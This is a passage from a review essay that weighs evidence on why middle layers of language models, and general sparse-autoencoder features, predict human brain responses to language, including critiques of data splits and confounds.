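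The regressions for voxels tuned to difficulty or abstractness selected 18 Matryoshka features on average. These predicted responses about as well as the residual stream did, and better than the JumpReLU features. A likely reason for the difference between the SAEs is absorption, which Matryoshka training reduces. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from a model trained on children's stories, where an ordinary SAE's feature for female words was not active on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" feature was active instead. To predict a voxel that responds to female characters, a regression would need both features, and with few sentences to learn from, it might well not select the "Lily" feature.

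The small number of features is weaker evidence for sparse coding than it seems. Lasso selected a similar number of coordinates from the residual stream, even though those coordinates mix many meanings. No method can reliably estimate hundreds of weights from only 160 training sentences, so the small number partly reflects the amount of data. It is also a count for each voxel, and the regressions used 828 different features across the language network.

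### Where surprisal is enough

Lepori and colleagues first applied the method to voxels whose tuning they already knew. For each person, they chose 20 voxels that responded more to difficult sentences, 20 that responded more to easy ones, and 20 each for abstract and concrete sentences. Surprisal alone was enough to predict responses in the voxels tuned to difficulty, but predictions for those tuned to abstract or concrete meaning also needed features for content.

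The selected features describe the second dimension in more detail. A feature for emotions raised the predicted response in 144 of the 160 voxels that responded more strongly to abstract sentences, and a feature for scenery lowered it in 156. A feature for people and events also lowered the predicted response in these voxels, but it did not reliably help predict responses in the voxels that responded more strongly to concrete sentences. The two groups are therefore not exact opposites, and a single scale from concrete to abstract would not have shown this.

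These selections were fairly stable for groups of voxels. When Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis on each half of the sentences, 11 of the 15 leading features were the same. But for individual voxels, only about a fifth to a quarter of the features selected in either half appeared in both, so one voxel's list of 18 features is a poor guide to exactly what that voxel responds to.

Surprisal's success in the difficulty-tuned voxels confirms that the method works, but we learn little new from it, because the researchers chose those voxels for following difficulty and not abstractness. The language network is a better test because they selected its voxels with a separate task.

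The results there differed by area. In the middle frontal gyrus, neither the SAE features nor the residual stream significantly improved on surprisal. Surprisal alone also predicted the other frontal areas relatively well. In the temporal areas, adding features clearly improved prediction (p < 0.001). This agrees with Tuckute and colleagues' finding that temporal language areas contain a larger share of voxels that prefer abstract sentences, but it is not independent support because both analyses use the same people and sentences. With eight people, the analysis could also have missed a small gain in the middle frontal gyrus.

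A sentence can have high surprisal because its words are rare, its grammar is unusual or it describes something implausible, so surprisal can partly reflect meaning. Tuckute and colleagues' first dimension correlated with measures of all three. Surprisal's success in predicting brain responses therefore doesn't establish that frontal areas predict upcoming words. It is equally compatible with those areas working harder when words are difficult to retrieve or combine.

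The result need not conflict with the low score of 0.087 that Guo, Wu and Yiu found for prediction features at the best layer of GPT-2 XL. Those features track the model's uncertainty about the next token, whereas surprisal measures how unexpected a word was once it arrived. After "She put the letter in the", a model may be quite certain that "envelope" comes next. If the speaker says "oven" instead, surprisal is high even though uncertainty was low. A brain area that responds to unexpected words could therefore track surprisal closely but uncertainty only weakly.

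In some voxels, neither surprisal nor any part of the layer predicted responses well. Lepori and colleagues selected 20 voxels per person that responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither of the two dimensions. Even the best sets of predictors reached an average correlation of only about 0.1 relative to the noise ceiling. The researchers identified a coherent subset tuned to content about people, but most of the selected voxels remain unexplained. Sparse features again performed about as well as the residual stream, but both predicted these voxels poorly.

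### The 128 most general features

The Matryoshka SAE orders its features from general to fine-grained, so Lepori and colleagues could test which level of detail predicts brain responses. Their regressions for the language network relied disproportionately on features from the first group of 128, which make up 0.4% of the dictionary. In separate regressions, these 128 general features predicted responses better than the more than 30,000 others combined. The same was true for the voxels chosen for their tuning to difficulty or abstractness.

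This comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger set, which contains 10,846 features that were active on at least one sentence, compared with 122 in the first group. By chance alone, about 540 features in the larger set and 6 in the first group would correlate with a voxel's training responses at the usual 5% threshold. A regression that selects from the larger set is therefore more likely to choose features that fail on new sentences. Lepori and colleagues tuned the lasso penalty on held-out data, which only partly solves this problem. They also tested one group at a time, and general features again did better. That comparison is fairer, at least between the first group and the second, which has only 342 active features.

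Fine-grained features also have less chance to be useful in a set of 200 sentences. If a feature is active on only one sentence, that sentence is either in the training data or in the test data, so the feature cannot improve any prediction. Lepori and colleagues reply that each group has a similar number of features that are active on at least 50 sentences (45, 48, 41, 51 and 37, from most general to most fine-grained). Inactivity alone therefore doesn't explain why the more fine-grained groups fail. But a feature that is active on a quarter of such varied sentences is unlikely to represent anything specific. We still don't know whether narrow features, such as one for poodles, would predict responses if people heard many sentences about dogs.

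It is also uncertain which features count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that features at a given level can still be redundant or combine several concepts, and that another training run may not produce the same ones. Lepori and colleagues varied the sentences but used only one trained Matryoshka SAE. A different SAE for the same layer might divide the layer's general content differently, but the overall result would probably be similar if the important information lies in the layer's main directions of variance.

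Some of the general features that predict brain responses are not semantic. Across the language network, the regressions most often selected the scenery feature and one of the first-token features. That first-token feature's average depends on a sentence's token count, and therefore on how many rare words the sentence contains. The average of a third commonly selected feature depends on token count in the same way. Voxels tended to respond more strongly to sentences with more tokens, even when the regression already included average surprisal.

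These features probably capture a part of processing difficulty that average surprisal misses, because two sentences can have the same average surprisal even if only one contains a rare word. The features would then be useful, but they would not be evidence that the brain represents anything similar to what they represent in Gemma. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* reports a more extreme example of this problem from another set of recordings, where untrained language models predicted responses surprisingly well but explained nothing beyond sentence length and position in the passage. Using sentences of equal length rules out that explanation here only if length means the number of words.

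Other leading features respond to emotions, people's actions, questions, technical vocabulary and statements about consequences. Guo, Wu and Yiu would presumably have classified several of these as semantic. The two groups therefore agree that meaning contributes to brain scores, but they disagree about how much of it is needed for prediction. Guo, Wu and Yiu used all 6,720 semantic features of one layer at once and did not test how few would have been enough. In their own comparison, about 100 yes/no questions predicted nearly as well, which is closer to Lepori and colleagues' result than the size of the semantic category suggests.

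### Replications with reading and stories

Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis on two older sets of recordings. In the first, five people read 1,000 varied sentences in a 3-tesla scanner. These recordings come from *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), which used an encoding model based on GPT to find new sentences that strongly raised or lowered responses in other people's language networks. Because the five people read each sentence only once, Lepori and colleagues could not estimate the reliability of single voxels, so they averaged the responses over the voxels in each language area and over the five people.

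Features again improved on surprisal least in the middle frontal gyrus and most in the anterior temporal area. The participants and scanner were different, and participants read the sentences instead of listening to them, but the 1,000 sentences included the 200 used in the main recordings.

The second replication used nine spoken stories of about five minutes each and responses averaged over a group of listeners. The SAE features had up to 100 preceding words of context, compared with at most five in the isolated sentences. Lepori and colleagues trained on eight stories and tested on the ninth, so neighbouring scans could not appear in both the training and test sets. They also excluded the first 100 seconds of each story from scoring, because slow changes at the start of a recording can inflate the scores.

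Matryoshka features again predicted brain responses almost as well as the residual stream, and temporal areas gained more from features than frontal areas did. The more general groups of features were also more predictive, and several of the leading features were the same as for the isolated sentences. This is the stronger replication because it uses different material and reproduces the result about general features, whereas the first tested only how much different areas gain over surprisal.

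However, averaging over people and whole brain areas removes responses that differ between people or between neighbouring voxels, where fine-grained features might be useful. The replications therefore support the preference for general features in the responses that people share, but don't show whether it also holds for the responses that averaging removes.

### Whether voxels are too coarse

Even a 1.8-millimetre voxel in the main recordings contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose one voxel contains four groups of neurons, one each for dogs, cats, horses and birds, and each group produces the same signal. The voxel then responds equally to all four animals. A general "animal" feature predicts its response perfectly and a "dog" feature predicts it badly, although every neuron is narrowly tuned.

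Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that general features might predict voxels best for this reason, but reply that a feature set can be coarse and still irrelevant to the brain. Such a set would fail to predict voxels, or would need many more features with less coherent meanings. In the example, a feature that groups dogs with Tuesdays and legal contracts is as broad as "animal" but does not predict the voxel. Gemma's general features can therefore succeed only if the distinctions the model makes at least partly match how neurons with similar tuning are grouped in the cortex.

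This is a good answer to the claim that the result is only an artifact of averaging, but it does not show that the brain lacks fine-grained features. Lepori and colleagues mostly limit their conclusion to voxels, which they say tend not to represent such features. They also note that some fine-grained features predict responses in individual people or small groups.

*Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* turned sentences into images and used a vision model's representations of them to predict brain responses. Averaging over more images for each sentence made the predictions more accurate, sometimes as accurate as those of large language models. Averaging may help because it removes the accidental details of each picture and keeps the gist, which would agree with the preference for general features. But several pictures may also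 fill in details that the sentence leaves unstated, such as the kitchen in which someone eats dumplings. In that case, language areas would represent more than a few broad features can describe.

### One layer and the middle-layer peak

Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers, and Lepori and colleagues tested two of them, both near the middle. At layer 14, they repeated the regressions for voxels tuned to difficulty or abstractness and got similar results, but the general-feature result comes only from layer 12. Their study can therefore show what a middle layer has in common with brain responses, but not why it predicts them better than an early or late layer does. The first 128 features of a Matryoshka SAE trained on layer 2 or layer 24 might predict brain responses just as well.

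Surprisal can't explain why some layers predict brain responses better than others, because it comes from the model's final output and has the same value for a sentence whichever layer supplies the other predictors. But including surprisal in every layer's regression could show where the peak at intermediate layers comes from. If layers differ mainly in the content they add beyond surprisal, prediction accuracy should peak clearly in the temporal areas and stay nearly flat across layers in the middle frontal gyrus, where features add little.

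General features could explain the peak if a language model's main distinctions best match the brain's in the middle layers. The most general features might mostly represent word forms in early layers and the choice of the next token in late layers. Guo, Wu and Yiu's counts are consistent with this, since lexical features are most common early and prediction features become more common with depth. They also found that the main directions of variance alone reached 83% of the full correlation at the best layer, which suggests that much of the useful information is in a layer's dominant structure. They did not report whether this share changes with depth.

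This idea resembles Antonello and Huth's feature-discovery account, but the two use "general" in different senses. Antonello and Huth call a representation general if it helps to reconstruct many other representations, whereas a Matryoshka feature is general if it helps to reconstruct many vectors from its own layer. A feature for the first token of a text, for example, helps to reconstruct Gemma's vectors but may have no counterpart in a translation model. Lepori and colleagues relate their result to *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021), which compared 100 representations from different networks and found that a few dimensions describe how they are related to one another, rather than the structure within a layer.

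Training a Matryoshka SAE on every layer, with the same group sizes each time, would test the idea directly. The first group would always contain 128 features, avoiding the main problem with the semantic categories, which change size with depth. If general features explain the peak, the first group's score should rise and fall more steeply across layers than the later groups' scores. If every group's score rises and falls in proportion to the full layer's score, general features would still predict brain responses compactly, but something else would have to explain why the middle layers predict them best.

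## The case that brain scores say little about model depth

The semantic and general-feature explanations both assume that depth makes an important difference to a layer's brain score, which sceptics doubt. The strongest version of their argument is that a language model predicts brain responses mainly because it represents the meanings of individual words, which every layer retains, and that much of the remaining prediction comes from simple properties of the recordings, such as how fast the speaker is talking. The layers would then differ only slightly, and choices of data and method could change which one scores highest. If so, the middle-layer peak leaves little for semantic features to explain.

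### Layers that predict alike

The most direct evidence comes from *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, by Yang, He and colleagues. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for just over an hour and a half, in English (49 people), Mandarin (35) or French (28). They averaged the recordings within 416 regions, or parcels, 400 in the cortex and 16 below it. Their main model was multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer network trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. They fitted encoding models to eight of the nine scanning runs and tested them on the ninth.

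The researchers tested whether brain scores differed between every pair of layers in each parcel. Most pairs showed no significant difference in most parcels. The only regular exception was in Mandarin, where layers 5 and 6 differed from layers 10 to 12 in a small number of parcels. The vectors were less similar the further apart the layers were, so the scores were not alike simply because the vectors were the same at every depth.

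Yang, He and colleagues repeated the test in English with two models that use only the preceding words. In the 12-layer GPT-2, 61 of the 66 pairs of layers did not differ in any parcel, and the other five differed in one parcel each. In Mistral, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, about a quarter of the pairs differed in at least one parcel. Layers 1 and 14 differed most, in 58 parcels (14%). Layer 14 is close to the middle of the network, so a middle-layer peak would produce this kind of difference.

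Even mBERT's average scores varied with depth. The researchers call the curve U-shaped but also say the middle layers performed better, so it presumably rises and then falls. Surprisal dropped most at the last layer and intrinsic dimensionality peaked at layer 10, so neither followed the curve. The curve was similar across large brain networks, and no consistent set of areas favoured deeper layers. The study therefore supports the view that the peak is a modest change in scores that depend mostly on information the layers share, but it doesn't show that the peak is absent.

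### How small a difference the study could detect

The scores in this study were very low, which makes differences between layers hard to detect. In English, mBERT's layer 12 averaged 0.014 over all parcels and 0.026 in its best network, the default mode network, a set of brain areas involved in following stories, among other things. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* reported much higher scores for the same collection, although its analysis differed in many ways.

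Other results in the two studies help estimate what differences between layers Yang, He and colleagues could have detected. In the SAE study by Guo, Wu and Yiu, GPT-2 XL's score rose by 56% from layer 4 to layer 24. From a starting score of 0.014, the same proportional rise would be about 0.008. Yang, He and colleagues also compared two ways of matching words to scans. The scores differed by 0.0066 on average, and the difference was significant in only 46 of the 416 parcels. A typical middle-layer peak might therefore also be significant in only about a tenth of the parcels. This estimate is rough because significance also depends on how consistent a difference is across listeners. Mistral's 58 parcels are about what we would expect from such a peak, but GPT-2's layers seem to differ by less.

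The researchers also gave the models only the current sentence as context, which averaged 15 words. A typical word in GPT-2 or Mistral therefore had about seven words before it. In the studies by Jain and Huth and by Toneva and Wehbe, middle layers needed more context than that to predict brain responses best. With so little context, later layers can add less to the meaning of the current word. mBERT has a different problem, because its vectors also reflect later words in the sentence that listeners had not yet heard.

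Averaging over parcels could also hide layer effects. If different layers best predict neighbouring groups of voxels within a parcel, the parcel's average may show no best layer. Yang, He and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to the story, models and methods they used. Their case is strongest for small models with short context and weakest for Mistral, the largest model they tested.

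### Static embeddings against contextual vectors

If word meaning explains most of the prediction, a static embedding should do nearly as well as a transformer. Yang, He and colleagues tested this with FastText, which gives each word 300 numbers whatever its context. They obtained the following average scores for the English listeners over all parcels:

| Predictors | Brain score |
|---|---|
| FastText | 0.0197 |
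| mBERT's input vectors, before any context | 0.0157 |
| mBERT's layer 12 | 0.0141 |

FastText also had a higher average score than mBERT in Mandarin and French. According to the paper's discussion, layer 12 scored higher than mBERT's input vectors, but the scores in its supplement show the opposite. The difference is only 0.0016 and was not significant in any single parcel.

Context still added some predictive power. When the researchers combined mBERT's input vectors with layer 12 in one regression, layer 12 explained unique variance in 46 parcels and the input vectors in none. Layer 12 is a poor choice for testing whether context helps, because it is the last layer and brain scores usually peak earlier. Comparing FastText with mBERT's best layer would be more informative.

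In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found a different result in three other datasets, where static embeddings consistently scored lower than contextual models. They analysed only areas that respond selectively to language and gave the models more context, up to 512 tokens for stories. Both choices probably favour contextual models. Static embeddings may therefore rival contextual models over the whole brain when context is short, but not in language areas when the models have more context.

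### How neighbouring scans inflate a score

Hadidi and colleagues are better known for the other half of the sceptical case, about what a brain score measures. They reanalysed Schrimpf and colleagues' three datasets, with recordings from ten people for the passages and five each for the sentences and the stories. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, had warned against relying on brain scores from these recordings.

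Their first concern is the shuffled split, which can put sentences from one passage in both the training and the test data. A regression can then exploit similarities between neighbouring brain responses, even when those similarities have nothing to do with language. A contiguous split instead keeps whole passages or stories together.

Suppose a person reads four passages of three sentences each. A researcher trains a regression on the brain responses to the first and third sentences of every passage and tests it on the responses to the second. The only predictors are labels for the four passages, so for each second sentence the regression predicts the average of the responses to the first and third sentences of the same passage.

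| Passage | First sentence (training) | Third sentence (training) | Prediction for second sentence | Measured response to second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The predictions correlate with the measured responses at r = 0.92, even though the predictors contain no information about the words. Perhaps the person was more alert during passage A, or the signal drifted. If the researcher instead holds out all of passage D, the regression has no training data for that label, so it predicts the same value for all three sentences.

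Hadidi and colleagues built a more flexible version of this baseline. They gave each moment in the recordings a code similar to those of nearby moments in the same passage, sentence or story, and unrelated to all the others. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. It accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, more than half in the ECoG data and nearly all in the story data. With contiguous splits, the baseline scored zero by design, and GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed significantly higher.

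Some of the baseline's success may still reflect language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic. The researchers acknowledge this, but they object that a shuffled split cannot separate the effect of a shared topic from the effect of closeness in time.

### Layer curves that reverse with the split

An inflated score would matter less here if it raised all layers equally. It does not. A layer whose vectors are similar within a passage and different between passages benefits more from a shuffled split. Hadidi and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL's layer curves under both kinds of split:

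| Recordings | Best layers, shuffled split | Best layers, contiguous split | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | Early and late | Intermediate | −0.60 to −0.86 |
| Sentences, ECoG | Later intermediate | Early intermediate | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Stories, fMRI | Later intermediate | Early | −0.65 to 0.46 |

The ranges cover three ways of combining the tokens that belong to one measurement: using only the last token, averaging them, or summing them. In the story data, the two curves were negatively correlated when the tokens were averaged or summed, but positively correlated when only the last token was used.

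These results support the sceptics in one respect, since a choice that many papers don't report can reverse the layer curve. But in the passage data, the middle-layer peak appears only with the better method, which doesn't shuffle, so shuffling hides the peak rather than creating it.

Elsewhere, the evidence for the peak also doesn't depend on shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues list Caucheteux and King, and Antonello and colleagues, among the researchers who used contiguous splits. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one shuffled the data. The story data are the exception, because early layers scored best. But GPT-2 XL explained almost no variance in those data, so how its scores vary by layer means little.

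Schrimpf and colleagues' best-known finding is that models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores. With contiguous splits, this correlation was no longer significant unless the comparison included static embeddings. Hadidi and colleagues limit this conclusion to the three datasets and note that studies with longer stories and more data often find the correlation.

### Position, word rate and word meaning

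Contiguous splits do not remove every problem. Hadidi and colleagues also tested how much they could predict from position and word rate alone. Position means where a sentence comes in its passage, where a word comes in its sentence, or how long a story has been running. Word rate is the number of words in a sentence or scan. For the passages, they added GloVe, a static embedding. They then measured how much of GPT-2 XL's explained variance these simple predictors could account for:

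| Recordings | Simple predictors | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance | Where GPT-2 XL adds significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | Position, word rate, GloVe | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences, ECoG | Position, word rate | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, fMRI | Position, word rate | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

The results were similar for three other language models. For the passages, this fits the sceptical view well, because most of what a large language model predicts about brain responses can also be predicted from word meanings and a few numbers about the layout of the text.

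The figures probably overstate the case against language models in general. The datasets are small, and noise affects regressions with thousands of predictors more than those with a few. The percentage for the stories is also unstable because GPT-2 XL explained so little variance there. A predictor for "third sentence" or "sixth word" may also reflect the language that usually comes at that point, because one of the passage experiments organised information consistently across its passages and many of the ECoG sentences had similar syntax. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the brain responds to position itself or to language that varies with it.

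Hadidi and colleagues' analysis also weakens one of the main arguments for the semantic explanation. Kauf and colleagues used the passage data, with shuffled splits, to argue that word meaning matters more than syntax. Position and word rate account for about 55% of the variance that GloVe explains in these data. To test syntax, Hadidi and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's vectors over sentences with the same structure but different content words. Position and word rate account for over 80% of the variance that these syntactic vectors explain. GloVe significantly improved on position and word rate in 7.6% of voxels, and the syntactic vectors in almost none. The results therefore still favor word meaning over syntax, but Hadidi and colleagues consider the passage data unsuitable for deciding which linguistic features matter.

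Word rate and position alone are unlikely to produce the middle-layer peak. They are the same for every layer, so they can affect the shape of the curve only if they are easier to extract from some layers than from others. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that sentence length, at least, becomes harder to recover through the middle layers, which should favour early layers. A direct test would add position and word rate to the regression for every layer and compare what each layer explains beyond them.

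### Evidence that brain scores depend on language knowledge

Several studies provide evidence against the broader suspicion that brain scores reflect little besides such confounds. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used the same collection of *Little Prince* recordings as Yang, He and colleagues, also from 112 people, but fitted an encoding model to each voxel. In six multilingual models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, they set the 1% of parameters that mattered most across languages to zero, which lowered the average correlation over the whole brain by 60%. If the scores came only from word rate or position, such a small, targeted change should have affected them less.

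However, the damage to the models was severe. In one of them, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million. Damage this severe could destroy word meanings as well as context, and sceptics already accept that word meanings predict brain responses. About 40% of the correlation remained on average, which leaves room for simpler explanations. Cui and colleagues used only the models' last layers and removed parameters from every layer, so their experiment does not test whether depth matters.

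Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 language models with three similar models trained on proteins, using 243 sentences from the passage data. The protein models did not predict brain responses, which rules out the idea that any trained transformer would predict them. But protein models also lack English word meanings, so the result is compatible with the sceptical view. Most of Parra's left-to-right models scored best in their final layers. If sentences from the same passage fell into both training and test data, this pattern would agree with the late-layer advantage that Hadidi and colleagues found with shuffled splits.

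Two further studies connect brain scores with what language models can do. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training and found that brain scores developed together with knowledge of linguistic rules. Word rate and position do not change during training, so they cannot explain an increase in brain scores unless training makes them easier to extract. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while still modelling the same text well. These models got worse at linguistic tasks, especially semantic and syntactic ones, which suggests that the information behind brain scores is also useful for language. Both findings count against a purely low-level explanation of brain scores, but neither shows that middle layers have a special advantage.

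### How the SAE studies hold up

The two main SAE studies avoid the worst of these problems. Guo, Wu and Yiu divided their 27 stories into four groups and tested on one group of six or seven whole stories at a time. A baseline that only captures similarity between neighbouring scans would score zero under this design, so this kind of leakage cannot explain their middle-layer peak.

Their encoding models contain only SAE features, with no separate predictors for word rate, position or sound. They accounted for word length and frequency only in the analysis of reading times. The features could easily carry information about word rate. Their activations are never negative, and the blood-response curve adds them up across neighbouring words, so fast speech tends to raise the total. Yang, He and colleagues also added up words this way, and their average score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0076 when they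 averaged the words within each scan instead. Word rate may explain part of that drop, but the second method also used five times as many predictors, which could have made the regression less reliable.

There are two reasons to think word rate did not create the semantic result. First, random features from the same layer are also summed over words, so word rate is fairly unlikely to explain the advantage of semantic features over random ones, though it could have affected the 94% figure. Second, the 1,800 or so lexical features at layer 24 predicted almost nothing. If word rate were a strong predictor in the voxels that Guo, Wu and Yiu used, a group that large would probably have predicted more.

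Their comparison with simple word meanings is weaker. The only predictors without context were four ratings of single words, such as concreteness. A static embedding such as FastText or GloVe would be a harder test. The published recordings include the time of every word, so other researchers could add a static embedding, word rate and position to the regression for each layer. If the middle layers kept their advantage over layers 4 and 44, neither word meanings nor these confounds could explain the peak.

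Lepori and colleagues used stronger controls in their main experiment. Their sentences were unrelated and all six words long, so neither a shared passage nor the number of words could help the prediction. They also fitted encoding models to features from the wrong sentences, a control they credit to Hadidi and colleagues, to measure how well the regression could predict without the right content. Every real set of features predicted better than the mismatched ones.

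Sentences with the same number of words can still take different amounts of time to say. Rare words are often long, so the features that track token count may reflect the speech's duration as well as its difficulty. Lepori and colleagues could check this by adding each sentence's duration as a predictor.

Their replication with stories needs such controls more, because it uses the Natural Stories collection. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate could explain nearly all of GPT-2 XL's success on story recordings from that collection. The replication leaves out the start of each story and averages the words in each interval instead of adding them up, which removes the most obvious effects of position and word rate. A regression with both as predictors would show whether any effects remain.

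## Whether different features map onto different cortical regions

If features for emotion best predicted one part of the cortex and features for places best predicted another, that would be good evidence that SAE features capture some of the distinctions of meaning that the brain makes. Word rate and position in a story could raise the score of almost any set of features, but they are much less likely to produce a map like that. Guo, Wu and Yiu report such a map as their main result. However, Lepori and colleagues found that features chosen to predict a voxel in one language area predicted voxels in the other language areas equally well.

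### Earlier maps of meaning

Guo, Wu and Yiu based their predictions on three earlier sources. The first was a 2009 meta-analysis of 120 brain-imaging studies that compared tasks that required thinking about word meanings with control tasks that were about as hard or harder. It linked meaning to seven regions, mainly in the left hemisphere, including much of the side of the temporal lobe, the inferior frontal gyrus, the angular gyrus in the lower parietal lobe, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, high in the frontal lobe near the midline.

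The second source was the map that Huth and colleagues made from their 985-number word vectors and brain responses to spoken stories. They found intricate patterns that seemed consistent across listeners. The Gallant Lab, which collected the recordings, describes most areas as representing groups of related concepts.

In *The Representation of Semantic Information Across Human Cerebral Cortex*, Deniz, Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues (2019) had nine people listen to stories and also read them one word at a time, with the same timing as the speech. In most areas that responded selectively to meaning, each voxel responded most strongly to very similar meanings in listening and reading, and an encoding model fitted to responses from one could predict responses to the other.

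The last two of these three research programmes overlap heavily, although Guo, Wu and Yiu call all three independent. Deniz and colleagues used stories from Huth and colleagues' study and represented each word with the same 985 numbers, and Huth was a co-author of the later study and one of its nine participants. Guo, Wu and Yiu's recordings also include stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, the series that both studies used. Agreement between their map and those two studies is therefore closer to a replication with new features than to a test on unrelated evidence.

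### Five kinds of meaning in five regions

At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, Guo, Wu and Yiu sorted the semantic features into five kinds: concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and places. They also divided their voxels into five regions and measured how well each kind of feature predicted each region, which gave 25 combinations. They predicted a combination if at least two of the three sources linked that kind of meaning to that region, and they report doing this before they examined the SAE results. Ten combinations qualified:

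| Kind of meaning | Predicted region | Sources cited | Brain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete things | Posterior temporal | 3 | 0.141 |
| Concrete things | Angular gyrus | 2 | 0.131 |
| Events | Posterior temporal | 2 | Not among the matches they list |
| Events | Inferior frontal | 1 | Not among the matches they list |
| Emotions | Anterior temporal | 3 | 0.128 |
| Emotions | Dorsomedial prefrontal | 2 | 0.121 |
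| Social and mental life | Inferior frontal | 2 | 0.119 |
| Social and mental life | Anterior temporal | 2 | 0.122 |
| Places | Angular gyrus | 3 | 0.135 |
| Places | Posterior temporal | 2 | 0.124 |

Which kind of feature predicted best depended on the region (p < 0.001). After a correction for multiple comparisons, seven of the 25 combinations were significant, and six of those seven were among the ten predictions. If the predictions had nothing to do with the results, seven significant combinations would include 2.8 predicted ones on average. The probability of six or more comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

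$$P(X \ge 6) = \frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{15}{1} + \binom{10}{7}\binom{15}{0}}{\binom{25}{7}} = \frac{3{,}150 + 120}{480{,}700} \approx 0.007 .$$

The paper's list of matches does not agree with this count. It names the eight combinations with scores in the table, all of them predicted, as the ones that passed the correction. If only six predicted combinations were significant, at least two of the eight missed the threshold, and the list omits a significant combination that was not predicted. The overall result holds either way, because if exactly those eight were significant, the probability would be much lower, about 0.00004. On either count, the paper reports no successful predictions for events.

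The hypergeometric calculation treats the 25 combinations as independent draws, although they share listeners, features and voxels. Guo, Wu and Yiu's second test handles this better. They correlated the ranks of the 25 scores with the predictions, coded as 1 or 0, and compared the result with correlations obtained after shuffling the labels for regions and kinds of meaning. The correlation was 0.72 (p < 0.001). With ten ones and fifteen zeros, the highest possible correlation was 0.85, which would occur if every predicted combination scored higher than all the others.

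This correlation could still be misleading if some regions are easier to predict than others, whatever the features. Posterior temporal cortex, where all semantic features together scored 0.312, has three predicted combinations, while dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, where they scored 0.247, has one. But if each kind of feature followed these regional differences, the correlation would be only about 0.23. A kind of feature that predicts well everywhere would not raise the correlation, because each kind has exactly two predicted regions. The map therefore seems to reflect real differences in which features predict which regions.

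A third test gave a correlation of 0.64, but it adds little independent evidence because it compared the same two grids of numbers in another way. Guo, Wu and Yiu provided more useful evidence by repeating the analysis with other ways of sorting the features. The rank correlation was 0.61 with seven groups based on 65 attributes of experience, and 0.54 with four groups based on the properties people list for objects. When they randomly changed a fifth of the original category labels, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.58.

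The students checked GPT-4's labels only for the broad categories, such as semantic and syntactic, so their checks don't show how accurately the semantic features were sorted into the five kinds. Some features don't fit any one kind. One that the researchers call ambiguous responded to "ancient Rome", "ran quickly" and "dark clouds". But sorting errors would normally make a map of the cortex less clear rather than make it match earlier work.

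Regions also differ only in degree. Correlations for individual combinations of feature type and region ranged from about 0.07 to 0.14, or 0.5% to 2% of the variance. Emotion features predict responses in anterior temporal cortex relatively well, but other features also predict them.

### Checking the predictions against their sources

The argument depends on the ten predictions being a fair summary of earlier research, and several are not. Guo, Wu and Yiu cite only Huth and colleagues for the prediction about events in inferior frontal cortex, although their own rule requires two sources. Removing this prediction would strengthen the result, assuming it was not among the six successes, because six of nine predictions would then have succeeded (p = 0.003).

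Two other predictions are more of a problem because they appear among the matches. One links places to posterior temporal cortex, but the passage that Guo, Wu and Yiu cite from the meta-analysis is about the angular gyrus and posterior parietal cortex, neither of which is in the temporal lobe. This leaves one source for the prediction. The other links emotions to dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. For this, they cite the meta-analysis on ventromedial and medial prefrontal cortex, and Huth and colleagues on prefrontal cortex in general. The ventromedial part is lower down than the dorsomedial part and has different functions.

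They also applied the rule unevenly. According to their summary, both the meta-analysis and Huth and colleagues link social content to the medial frontal lobe. That is at least as good a reason to predict social features in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex as they had for their prediction about emotions, but they did not make that prediction.

The meta-analysis supports fewer of the predictions than their summary suggests. For eight of the ten, they cite a table that gives examples of tasks of unequal difficulty and lists no brain regions. The meta-analysis did associate knowledge of tools and actions with posterior temporal cortex, and concrete concepts, as opposed to abstract ones, with the angular gyrus. But it found too few studies of emotion or the locations of objects to map them separately, and it had no separate map for social knowledge. Its discussion connects emotion with ventromedial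 prefrontal cortex, whereas its map for concrete concepts includes dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

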